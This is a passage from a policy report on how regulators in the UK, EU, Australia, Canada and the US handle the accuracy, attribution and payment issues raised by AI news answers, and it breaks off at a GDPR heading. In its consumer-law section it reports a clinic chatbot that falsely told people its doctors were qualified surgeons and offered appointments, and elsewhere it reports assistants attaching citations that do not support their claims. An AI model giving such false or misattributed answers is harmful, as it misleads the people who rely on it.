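Every conduct requirement must serve at least one of three aims in the Act: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA relied on the first and third. Fair dealing means that the firm treats its users, including publishers, fairly and on reasonable terms. Trust and transparency means that users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether to use it. A requirement must also be on a list of permitted types. The CMA based the controls on its power to stop Google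 from making publishers accept its AI services as a condition of appearing in search, and the attribution duty on its power to make Google give "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about general search.

On a natural reading, "accurate" in that last power describes what Google tells people about its search service, not whether an AI Overview gives the right date for an election. The CMA could probably use the power to make Google publish an error rate, because that is information about the service, but it would struggle to use it to set a maximum error rate.

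The attribution rule requires Google to have adequate systems, so one wrong credit is not a breach. The rule would address some of the faults in the EBU study well. If an AI Overview credited CBC but linked only to other organisations, as Gemini did, the CMA could treat this as evidence that Google's systems were inadequate. But an answer that correctly credited a 2006 BBC article while using it as proof of a current vaccine trial would satisfy the rule. An answer that attributes invented words to a BBC reporter credits the BBC with something it did not publish. This is surely inaccurate attribution, but the CMA's guidance does not settle the point.

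Enforcement depends on what the CMA decides to measure. Its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), suggests counting how many links appear in AI answers and how often, or gathering evidence on whether users trust them. Neither would have revealed that Gemini's claim about fentanyl tariffs linked to a White House page that described something else. It would be better to have people open a sample of links and check whether each page supports the sentence it is attached to, which they could do without taking a view on tariffs.

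The requirement defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a site in the Pravda network has the same right as the BBC to be credited. The CMA therefore does not have to decide who counts as a trusted news provider, but the rule also does nothing to steer Google towards better sources. A clear credit would at least show users that a story came from Pravda.

### What happened to the factuality metrics

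The January draft went further on accuracy. Under its guidance, Google was expected to describe how it improves factuality and handles errors, and to publish factuality metrics that would help publishers decide whether to let Google use their work. Google objected that it already had every reason to be accurate. It argued that the disclosures would reveal sensitive information to rivals and help bad actors game its systems, but would be useless to publishers.

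The CMA dropped the metrics from its final decision for three reasons. It noted that AI answers are probabilistic and cannot always be completely accurate. It thought that making only Google publish such figures could put Google at a competitive disadvantage. And it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services.

The first reason is weak, because an error rate is needed only for a system that makes mistakes. Since answers vary, a regulator should measure accuracy by asking many questions repeatedly, but the variation is no argument against measuring it.

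The second is much stronger. Suppose Google published an error rate of 12% and its rivals published nothing. Some users might leave Google for an assistant that was wrong 20% of the time, so the disclosure would leave them worse informed. The obvious remedy is to require the provider of every large assistant to publish an error rate calculated in the same way, but a conduct requirement can bind only a designated firm.

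The CMA could still have asked to see the figures in confidence. In January it proposed that Google's compliance reports include user feedback data and updates on how Google measures factuality. The final list of contents, in the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, doesn't mention feedback data, but it includes any relevant supporting data, and the CMA can demand more. A confidential error rate would not help users choose, but it would show the CMA whether Google's systems were improving, without giving Google's rivals an advantage.

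The third reason best shows how a competition authority thinks about accuracy. There was little public evidence, partly because companies do not publish their error rates. The EBU study covered Gemini but not AI Overviews. The NPR and NewsGuard test found that AI summaries in search handled foreign propaganda worse than chatbots did, though it covered only one kind of falsehood. But even good comparative evidence would show only whether Google is less accurate than its rivals, and what matters to readers is whether the answers are right. If every assistant got a fifth of its news answers wrong, the public would be misinformed, but the CMA would have no failing specific to Google to correct.

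Google must publish an account of how it ensures and measures factuality, including what it does about errors. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* allow Google to leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate interests, but it must tell the CMA what it has withheld and why. Google told the CMA that human raters check how closely sample AI Overviews follow their source pages, so it presumably has some figures already. Those figures would not measure whether the overviews are true, because a faithful summary of a false page would score well.

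### Why there is no complaints process

Iconic Media, a local news publisher, told the CMA that it could not check AI answers by hand at the necessary scale. It asked for alerts when its material appeared and a quick way to have wrong or misleading uses corrected. Guardian Media Group and the press regulator Impress wanted publishers to be able to request corrections when Google misattributed their work.

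The CMA refused to require this. It said that Google might have to deal with complaints from a significant share of the several billion websites in its index. It had also pointed out in January that AI answers vary so much that it is hard to reproduce the one a complaint is about. Publishers and users can already use the "thumbs down" button under an AI answer to mark it as factually incorrect, and a publisher that remains unhappy can withdraw the affected page.

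The cost argument is fair if anyone with a website can demand a reply. The case for the existing feedback button is weaker. Google receives hundreds of thousands of thumbs up and down a day worldwide. AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), so that is at most about one piece of feedback a month for every 80 users. This feedback, like complaints to Ofcom, also depends on someone recognising the error. The CMA accepted in January that the button was not a two-way channel and that publishers could not see the data Google collected from it.

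Withdrawing a page protects the publisher more than the reader. Suppose an AI Overview wrongly says that the BBC has reported a minister's resignation. If the BBC withdraws the article, its name should disappear from the answer. But Google can still answer the question from other pages, which may be worse, and without the BBC's correct report. Google similarly argued against page-level controls on the grounds that there was no guarantee that publishers who used them would be addressing systematic problems.

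Google must explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing credits, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement*, a summary published in August. Google does not have to answer publishers individually or correct anything by a deadline, so this falls short of a complaints process.

### The fair ranking requirement

Two weeks later, the CMA imposed a second rule, the *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). Google must rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside its AI search features. It must also explain how it ranks results and warn publishers of material changes.

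The rule against unfair ranking criteria affects which pages an AI Overview draws on, so it has some bearing on accuracy. Google could not, for example, leave a newspaper out of its AI answers for criticising the company. But the rule does not require good criteria. A ranking system that applied the same standard to every site could comply even if it regularly misclassified satire as news.

The fair ranking rule is more useful as a model for handling complaints. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to pass on the details to the CMA if at least 50 different publishers send it feedback about a material change within 30 business days of the change taking effect. Google then has up to 15 more business days to do so. It must also offer a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually excluded from its index.

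The CMA could adapt the same idea to attribution. Google would have to tell the CMA if 50 publishers reported invented quotations after a model update, but would not have to answer every complaint. The CMA would then learn of recurring faults without imposing the cost that worried it. A threshold of 50 might be too high for errors about news in Welsh or about one region, where there may be fewer than 50 publishers.

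### Whether opt-outs put pressure on Google

The CMA expects much of the improvement in accuracy to come from opt-outs. It argues that if publishers can leave AI answers without losing their place in search, Google has to give them reasons to stay, such as better attribution and fewer errors. Google made much the same argument against any attribution duty. The CMA had already said in January that opt-outs would help but would not be enough on their own, and it kept the duty.

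For this to work, a publisher has to notice that Google is misreporting it, and then decide that the damage outweighs the visitors it gets from AI answers. Iconic Media's evidence suggests that many will not notice. The decision is difficult because publishers compete. If the Guardian withdraws its report on an election, Google can use the Independent's, and the Independent may gain the credit and the clicks. Publishers might all get better treatment if they withdrew together, but each has a reason to stay if the others leave.

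Some publishers told the CMA in the consultation that AI Overviews are now so prominent that they would not dare to opt out. Several asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so that they could opt out of one and stay in the other. Many wanted Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google's settings. The CMA thought separate crawlers would be about as effective but more expensive, and that more settings would make the choice too complicated. Publishers also objected to an exception that lets Google use datasets open to everyone, even if these contain pages the publishers have withheld, but the CMA kept it.

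A publisher can also agree not to opt out, as some new deals with Google require, according to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*. The CMA's guidance allows such agreements. They may be good business for the publishers, and the CMA says it will bring forward work on fair payment if it needs to. But a publisher that has signed one can no longer threaten to opt out over errors.

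### Compliance so far

Google began to comply before it had to, and on the day of the decision it started testing a switch with some British sites in Search Console, its dashboard for website owners. According to InternetUA, the switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Google's Discover feed. A site that opts out gets no traffic from any of them, but its ordinary ranking should not suffer. *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google also agreed to add clearer credits and links to AI Overviews. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). Publishers elsewhere may therefore benefit from a British rule, though they could not enforce it for answers shown outside the UK.

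Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026, the date by which Google had to supply click data. Some publishers, including the Daily Mail, wanted that data before testing the opt-out, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*. Low use of the controls before December is therefore poor evidence that publishers are content.

The page-level control is not due until 3 March 2027. Google said it needed nine months to build it, and the CMA agreed. Until then, publishers may lack the remedy the CMA offered in place of a complaints process, and may have to withdraw a whole section of a site because of one misreported article.

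Google must send its first compliance report to the CMA by 3 January 2027. The CMA expects to order Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version afterwards. In January 2026 the CMA had also wanted an independent audit at the start, which would test whether withheld pages still appeared in AI answers. Google called outside audits disproportionate, and the final decision relies on Google's own reports. The CMA can still commission an expert report if it has doubts.

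If Google breaches the requirement, the CMA can order it to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Act normally gives the CMA six months to complete a conduct investigation, far less time than a typical case takes under the EU's Digital Services Act. But setting up the rules took nearly two years, from January 2025, when the CMA opened its investigation into Google's market power, until the attribution duty took effect.

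### Gemini, ChatGPT and the limits of designation

The CMA's rules treat similar Google products differently. Publishers can keep their work out of the Gemini assistant, because Google collects their pages through its powerful position in search and could use them to gain an advantage elsewhere. But Google does not have to credit those pages properly in Gemini's answers or explain how it measures whether the answers are factual. The rules do not cover ChatGPT, because the CMA has designated only Google in general search.

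| Duty in the UK | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini assistant | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let publishers withhold content from training and grounding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explain how the service uses publishers' content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give publishers data on appearances and clicks | Yes | No | No |
| Take reasonable steps to attribute clearly and accurately | Yes | No | No |
| Explain how the company ensures and measures factuality | Yes | No | No |
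| Rank sources by objective, non-discriminatory criteria | Yes | No | No |

The CMA said it had not intervened on Gemini's attribution because it expected competition from other assistants to make Google credit its sources effectively. The EBU study casts doubt on this. In mid-2025 Gemini was already competing with ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, yet most of its answers had significant sourcing problems. Even allowing for the wording of the test, competition had not produced good attribution by then, perhaps because most users rarely open the links and so don't notice bad ones.

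Google complained that parts of the requirement could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". Heavier restrictions make sense as a response to Google's market power, since a publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers without disappearing from Google Search. But the complaint is reasonable when it comes to accuracy, because a false claim about a polling station does the same harm to a voter in ChatGPT as in an AI Overview, regardless of the company's power over publishers.

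To extend the rules to OpenAI, the CMA would have to designate the company for one of its own activities. It would need to show that OpenAI's power was entrenched, which is difficult in a fast-growing market with several strong rivals. A new investigation could take nine months, and the CMA could not impose any rule until it ended. Even then, the CMA would have power over only one more company, and there would still be no general duty for assistants.

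The CMA is also trying to make it easier for people to leave Google. In September it proposed that Chrome users on desktop computers and iPhones should have to choose a search service from a screen with 12 places, open to AI assistants as well as search engines (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). It published the responses to this proposal on 26 October (CMA, 2026, *Google's general search services*).

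More choice would help accuracy if people could tell which assistant made fewer mistakes, but someone who asks about the news usually cannot. Error rates measured the same way for each assistant would help them choose. Measures to increase choice may also have little effect on the market. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a technology policy centre in Washington, expected the CMA's January package to change market shares only marginally. KGI (2026) cited evidence that EU measures had reduced the shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%.

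### The European Commission's two routes

The European Commission is investigating under ordinary competition law whether Google abused a dominant position by using publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. It opened the case in December 2025 and had not closed it when the CMA made its decision in June. The CMA said it would take account of developments abroad.

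The Commission's route is usually slower than the CMA's. The CMA could set rules for Google's future conduct once it had designated the company, but the Commission must prove that particular conduct was an abuse, and it has no deadline. Its case over Google's shopping service took more than six years from opening to fine. In the current case, the Commission can order Google to stop the abuse if it proves one, or accept binding commitments without finding an infringement. Either could produce an opt-out like the British one.

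The Commission's concerns are payment, choice and access to data, not wrong answers. It could argue in principle that a dominant company lets the quality of its answers fall because users have no alternative. It would then have to show that stronger competition would have made the answers more accurate. The EBU results would not help it show this, because the four rival assistants did about equally badly on accuracy and quotations.

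The other route is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets standing rules for "gatekeepers", firms whose services many businesses depend on to reach customers. The DMA has covered Google Search since 2023. Among other things, Google may not favour its own services in ranking and must give business users fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. Publishers could argue that placing an AI Overview above their links is favouritism, as the German media authorities found under their own law. The Commission would first have to decide that the summary is a separate service and not a better way of showing search results.

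ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) does not bring it under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but it makes a DMA designation easier. The two laws define a search engine in almost the same words. The main objection under the DSA was that ChatGPT is not an "intermediary", and the DMA's definition does not require a search engine to be one. The DMA also covers "virtual assistants", meaning software that answers requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. ChatGPT might also fit that description when it books a table or makes a purchase.

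OpenAI is probably large enough to be a gatekeeper under the DMA, but its search service is too new to meet the usual test. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Investors value OpenAI at several times that amount, and ChatGPT's search function alone far exceeds the threshold for monthly users. But a service must normally have met the user thresholds in each of the last three financial years, and OpenAI opened web search to all ChatGPT users only in the winter of 2024–25. ChatGPT could hardly meet that test as a search engine before the end of 2027.

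The Commission can designate a company earlier, after a market investigation, if its position is not yet entrenched but soon will be. But it can then apply only a limited set of duties. These leave out the ban on self-preferencing and the right to fair access, the two that publishers would most want to use against ChatGPT.

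## What news bargaining codes teach

The CMA has so far left payment for news to negotiation between Google and publishers. Australia and Canada instead passed bargaining codes, laws that push large platforms to pay news publishers and provide for arbitration if the two sides can't agree. Neither law sets a standard of accuracy, but both show what a government can get from Google and Meta by threatening to regulate them, and what happens when a company would rather stop carrying news than comply.

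### How Australia's 2021 code works

In April 2020 the Australian government asked its competition authority, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), to draft a bargaining code, according to the encyclopedia article *News Media Bargaining Code*. Parliament passed it in February 2021. The code lets the Treasurer designate a platform that has much more bargaining power than Australian news businesses. The Treasurer must first consider whether the platform already makes a significant contribution to Australian journalism through its own deals, so a platform that pays enough can hope to avoid designation.

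A designated platform must negotiate in good faith with any registered news business that asks. If negotiation and mediation fail, the dispute over payment can go to an arbitration panel. Each side submits one figure, and the panel must pick one of the two, except in rare cases where both would do serious harm. This method, called final-offer arbitration, discourages extreme demands.

In an invented example, a platform offers a publisher A$3 million a year. The panel's estimate of a fair price is equally likely to fall anywhere between A$3 million and A$7 million, and the panel will pick the offer closer to its estimate. The publisher wins if the estimate is above the midpoint of the two offers.

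| Publisher asks for | Chance that the panel picks it | Average award | Award if the panel split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$5 million | 75% | A$4.5 million | A$4 million |
| A$7 million | 50% | A$5 million | A$5 million |
| A$9 million | 25% | A$4.5 million | A$6 million |
| A$11 million | 0% | A$3 million | A$7 million |

If the panel chose the midpoint between the two offers, the publisher would gain by asking for as much as possible. Under the Australian rule, it does best by asking for A$7 million. If the platform offered nothing against that demand, its average payment would rise from A$5 million to about A$6.1 million. Both sides can work this out in advance, so they have good reason to settle near A$5 million and avoid the risk.

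The code divides the work among three authorities. The ACCC designed the rules and enforces them. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, decides which news businesses qualify. The Treasurer, a politician, decides whether to designate a platform but doesn't choose which publishers may benefit from the threat of designation. This separation is worth copying in any law on accuracy.

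### What the threat achieved

In February 2021, while Parliament was still debating the code, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week. It restored news after the government agreed to change the bill, according to the News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector*. Google and Meta then signed three- and five-year deals with virtually all publishers and have paid around A$1 billion, Rod Sims wrote in The Guardian. Sims calls the code "extremely successful", but he chaired the ACCC when the agency designed it. The companies made these payments even though the Treasurer never designated any platform under the code.

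The code's weakness was that it applies only to platforms that carry news. In 2024 Meta announced it would not renew its deals, saying that "people don't come to Facebook for news and political content", as The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* reports. Google renewed many of its own. The Treasurer could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have removed news again and owed nothing. It had already removed news in Canada.

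### Canada after Meta's withdrawal

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 borrowed much from the Australian code, but it covers any company that meets criteria in the law, whereas in Australia the government chooses which companies to cover (Policy Options, 2026). Google negotiated an exemption in return for C$100 million a year until 2029, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). An independent body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, shares out the money. Meta refused to pay, and by 9 August 2023 it had blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada.

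*Old News, New Reality* (2024), a report by the Canadian research group Media Ecosystem Observatory, compared about three and a half weeks of social media posts from before the block with the same weeks a year later. It found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across all the major platforms. About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media no longer posted there. The group estimated that Canadians saw news posts 11 million fewer times a day, but this figure is rough because it relies on American data about how many views each like or comment represents.

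Some news still got through because people posted screenshots of articles in political groups. The number of screenshots tripled in four months. But the researchers found no sign that Canadians had replaced the missing news with news from other platforms. In July 2024 only 22% of Canadians knew about the block, and 70% of Facebook users said they still used the site for news. Meta lost no user engagement, according to a study that Nieman Lab reported.

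It is harder to establish whether people saw more falsehoods. According to The Star's *Analysis-When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024), NewsGuard found that the share of engagement going to sources it considers unreliable rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the block to 6.9% in the 90 days after. If that is a share of engagement with all news sources, a fall of about 70% in engagement with reliable outlets would be enough to cause the rise, even if nobody saw any more unreliable material. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that Facebook engagement fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones, so this may well explain most of the rise, though what Canadians saw was still less reliable on average.

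Meta's news block in Canada may soon end. Rachel Curran, Meta Canada's head of public policy, hopes to restore news by the end of 2026 and expects trade talks with the United States to settle the matter, according to a Politico report quoted in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026). The culture minister would not discuss the government's talks with Meta (Global News, 2026, *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*). Under the rumoured terms, Meta would get an exemption from the Online News Act without paying for links, and would instead seek AI licences with publishers of its choice. Separately, a committee of Canadian MPs has asked the government to consider updating the Act for AI.

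### Australia's charge and the AI exception

Australia responded to Meta with the News Bargaining Incentive, which took effect on 27 August 2026, according to the ATO, the country's tax office. The incentive is a 2.75% charge on Australian digital advertising revenue, and it applies to corporate groups that earn more than A$250 million of that revenue from a large social media or search service (KPMG, *Australia*, 2026). Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn must pay whether or not they carry news, according to Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026).

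A company can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news groups. Each dollar it pays a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar to a small or medium one cancels A$2. A hypothetical company with A$1 billion in relevant revenue would owe A$27.5 million if it refused to bargain, 50% more than the roughly A$18.3 million it could pay large publishers to cancel the whole charge.

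Payments to one news group can cancel at most 25% of the charge. The government had cut this limit to 17% a week before the bill went to Parliament, then restored it after the publishers Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). A platform would have had to pay at least six groups to cancel the whole charge under the 17% limit, whereas payments to four large groups can cancel it under the 25% limit, provided that four others also receive some payment.

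The law doesn't seem to apply to most standalone AI assistants. It excludes search services that "solely or primarily" use large language models, but not those that merely use them to summarise or interpret results, according to the law firm JWS (2026). It therefore applies to Google Search, including its AI Overviews. KPMG describes the exclusion as covering standalone AI services that answer without an underlying internet search, so the law may apply to ChatGPT when it searches the web. On JWS's wording, ChatGPT would still be excluded because it relies mainly on a language model. In the EU, the same search function led to ChatGPT being classed as a very large online search engine.

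The Law Council of Australia's *News bargaining incentive* (2025) warned that fixed definitions of search and social media would be too rigid for a changing market. The definition could eventually help even Google, which might argue that its search engine has come to rely primarily on language models. The offset may be broader than the charge, because it counts payments for news that any company in the group makes publicly available online. A news licence for Gemini might therefore reduce Google's bill, even though Gemini is not subject to the charge.

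### Which outlets AI assistants use

Licences already affect which news people get from AI assistants. *Revealed* (2026) summarises a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. The institute put 100 randomly generated news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, with personalisation turned off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the queries.

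ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC, but Perplexity used it for 36% of queries and AI Overviews for 52.5%. The most-cited outlet accounted for 34% of journalistic sources in the answers, according to IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026). The sample is small, and the 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points. But an outlet missing from 100 answers probably has a true share below 3%, so chance alone does not explain the BBC's absence.

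IPPR points to licensing and blocking as causes. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies away from its content. ChatGPT appears to comply, but Perplexity used BBC material even though the BBC had threatened it with legal action the year before. Licensing is probably not the whole explanation, since the Guardian was also the top source in Gemini, at 53%. The Guardian's website is also free to read, while the Telegraph's mostly isn't.

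### What payment does for accuracy

A licence can improve an assistant's sources by providing full paywalled articles, with their dates and later corrections, and the contract can require proper credit and working links. Licence fees also help pay for reporting. IPPR notes that Google users are almost half as likely to click on news links when an AI Overview appears, and that publishers expect their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years. If local papers close and no journalist attends a council meeting, assistants will not be able to report on it accurately.

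However, access to journalism does not by itself make a model's answers accurate. In the EBU study, a fifth of the answers had significant accuracy problems even though broadcasters had lifted their blocks, giving the assistants roughly the access a free licence would. The IPPR study counted sources but did not score answers for accuracy, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's answers were more accurate because it had access to the Guardian, or less accurate because it lacked access to the BBC.

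Licensing can also narrow the range of sources. A company that has paid for one newspaper has an incentive to use it more, and will usually approach the best-known publishers first. According to MediaPolicy.ca, Meta has AI licences with Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and Le Monde, but with no Canadian outlet. Park (2026) reports in *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help* that critics say Australia's charge also favours large outlets. A reader in a small town may then get more answers based on national papers, which are reliable about Parliament but rarely cover the town.

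IPPR proposes collective licensing, in which publishers negotiate together so that a wide range of them get paid. IPPR would start with the CMA, which already has powers over Google. This would protect small publishers better than separate deals. But the CMA's designation of Google in general search covers AI Overviews, which already used the BBC for about half of the queries. It does not cover ChatGPT or Gemini, where the BBC was missing. Payment also would not bring the BBC back unless the BBC agreed to license its work.

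IPPR also wants standardised "nutrition labels" on AI news, so that people can see where answers come from and how companies shape them. The labels could list the sources, their dates and any payments to them. But a list of respectable sources might make people trust an answer that misreports them. The label should therefore include the assistant's error rate in a standard independent test, and every large assistant should have to carry it. IPPR found that an assistant's choice of sources can change overnight, so the service would have to generate a new list of sources for each answer.

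### Using the same tools for accuracy

A government could use the threat of designation to improve accuracy as well as to extract payment. It could offer not to designate a company that let independent testers in, published its error rates and fixed recurring faults by a deadline. This could bring results faster than writing a detailed code, since Google and Meta signed their Australian deals without being designated. Promises about accuracy are harder to measure than payments, so companies should have to publish their commitments in full, unlike the Australian deals, whose terms are mostly secret. Final-offer arbitration would be of little use here, except perhaps to decide what a company should pay for the testing.

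The threat also has to last. Meta stopped paying when its deals expired, and foreign governments can weaken the threat. An analysis from the Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) suggests that American objections helped shape the final design of Australia's charge. If a minister can drop a designation in return for a trade concession, companies may prefer to wait.

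Withdrawal would be more dangerous with an AI assistant than it was with Facebook. When Facebook blocks news, its users see fewer articles, but an assistant that stopped using news sites could still answer questions about the news from its training data or from worse pages. If the law imposed duties only on assistants that use news articles, a company could escape them by using none, and its answers would get worse. The duty should apply to any large service that answers questions about current affairs, whatever sources it uses, just as Australia's new charge applies to platforms that carry no news. Judging by Canada, few users would notice the change. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (2026) reports that only 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users there know that news outlets can't publish on those platforms. An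 assistant should have to tell users when it has lost access to major news sources.

Paying publishers also requires someone to decide who counts as a publisher. ACMA registers a news business only if it passes tests of content, Australian audience and professional standards. A publisher can pass the standards test by following the press council's rules or comparable rules of its own, so ACMA doesn't have to judge individual stories. But ACMA is still a state body keeping a list of recognised news organisations in a country where nobody needs a licence to publish.

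ACMA created the list to establish who could bargain under the 2021 code, but it now also determines who can share in the money if platforms pay the charge instead of making deals. The communications department will divide most of that money according to how many editorial workers each outlet employs, UTS explains. The count includes reporters and editors but not presenters or opinion writers. Small, regional and some other outlets get 20% extra per worker, and the minister can change that figure by regulation.

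If the list were also used to tell AI assistants to prefer registered outlets, ACMA's decisions would affect whose account of an election people read, as well as who gets paid. A newsroom that ACMA turned down, or that refused on principle to apply, could disappear from the assistants' answers even if its reporting was more accurate than its registered rivals'.

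## Consumer protection, data protection and the courts

Consumer law bans misleading information, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep data about people accurate. Both apply to companies of any size, so an authority could use them against OpenAI or DeepSeek without first designating the company or deciding who counts as a news publisher. People and businesses harmed by a false answer can also sue. But each of these routes covers only falsehoods about certain subjects, which exclude most public affairs.

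### How consumer law defines a misleading claim

Under EU consumer law, a company misleads people if it gives false or deceptive information that is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. This is usually a decision about whether to buy something, but it can also be about whether to use a free service. Leaving out information people need for such a decision can be misleading too, and in neither case does the company have to intend to deceive anyone.

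A German court has applied this test to a chatbot on the clinic website of two cosmetic doctors who call themselves Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had that qualification, and the website had never claimed they did. A consumer association sued. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that people know AI makes mistakes.

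The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected both arguments on 12 May 2026, in a ruling published by the association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW. It treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, as it showed soon after the complaint by adding a filter that stopped the false answers. The court also thought many consumers especially trust a computer's answer, because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes than people. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a Canadian one from 2024, in which Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The Hamm court allowed a further appeal.

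The clinic lost because the false answer concerned its own doctors and could bring in patients. If the chatbot had named the wrong health minister, the error would hardly have affected anyone's choice of clinic, and the association would probably have had no case. The same limit applies to general assistants, because someone who asks ChatGPT which side broke a ceasefire is not usually deciding whether to buy anything.

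### Italy's cases over invented answers

An assistant's user does make one relevant decision, which is whether to use it. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, based a case on this decision. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations, which it suspected was an unfair commercial practice under the Italian Consumer Code, according to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”*. The authority considered information about this risk essential to an informed choice, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*.

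DeepSeek replied that nobody has found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that it was already reducing them by improving its training data and having its models consult outside sources (GALA, *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*). Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported in January that the authority had ended the case in return for binding commitments. In April, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and against NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots.

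The authority did not find that any of the three companies had broken the law. The companies added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows and clearer information for people who have not yet signed up. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations. If a company doesn't keep its promises within 120 days, the authority can reopen the case and fine the company up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

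The DeepSeek case took about seven months, which is fast for this field, and it bound a company with far fewer ties to Europe than Google has. But the remedy mostly informs users about the assistant rather than making it more accurate. The same warning appears whether an assistant gets 5% or 40% of its answers wrong, and it appears under correct answers too.

The authority's reasoning could support a stronger remedy. If people need to know that an assistant makes mistakes, they also need to know roughly how often. A consumer authority could treat a failure to publish error rates as a misleading omission. This approach would apply to every assistant, whereas the CMA's conduct requirements bind only Google. The authority would first have to choose a common test for measuring error rates.

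### Consumer enforcement in the UK and the US

The CMA could try this itself, because it enforces consumer law as well as competition law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains much the same test as EU law and covers false information about a product, a trader or "any other matter relevant to a transactional decision". Until April 2025 the CMA had to go to court to stop a misleading practice. It can now rule that a company has broken the law, order it to stop and compensate customers, and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its first cases under the new powers, opened in November 2025, were about online pricing and sales tactics.

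Advertising would be the easiest place to start with AI assistants. Perplexity, for example, has described itself as providing "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers to any question", and the CMA could ask what evidence it has for that. The EBU study gives reason to doubt the claim, but its results date from mid-2025, so the CMA would need newer ones. A company could also end the case by changing its slogan without improving its answers.

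The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can likewise act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and it expects companies to have evidence before they advertise. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed in its advertising that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent tests on general text had found it to be 53% accurate. The resulting order bars Workado from claiming that its detector is accurate without reliable evidence. In another case, DoNotPay paid $193,000 because it had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the service was as good as a human lawyer.

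A state case dealt more directly with invented answers. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Authorities have no such claim to check when a company never publishes an error rate.

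The FTC once went beyond advertising, in a case against Rytr, an AI writing service. It objected that the tool could turn a few words from a user into a detailed product review with invented specifics. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. A false answer about a tariff or a court ruling would be even harder to bring under this law because, unlike Rytr's reviews, it doesn't concern something people buy.

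### Accuracy under the GDPR

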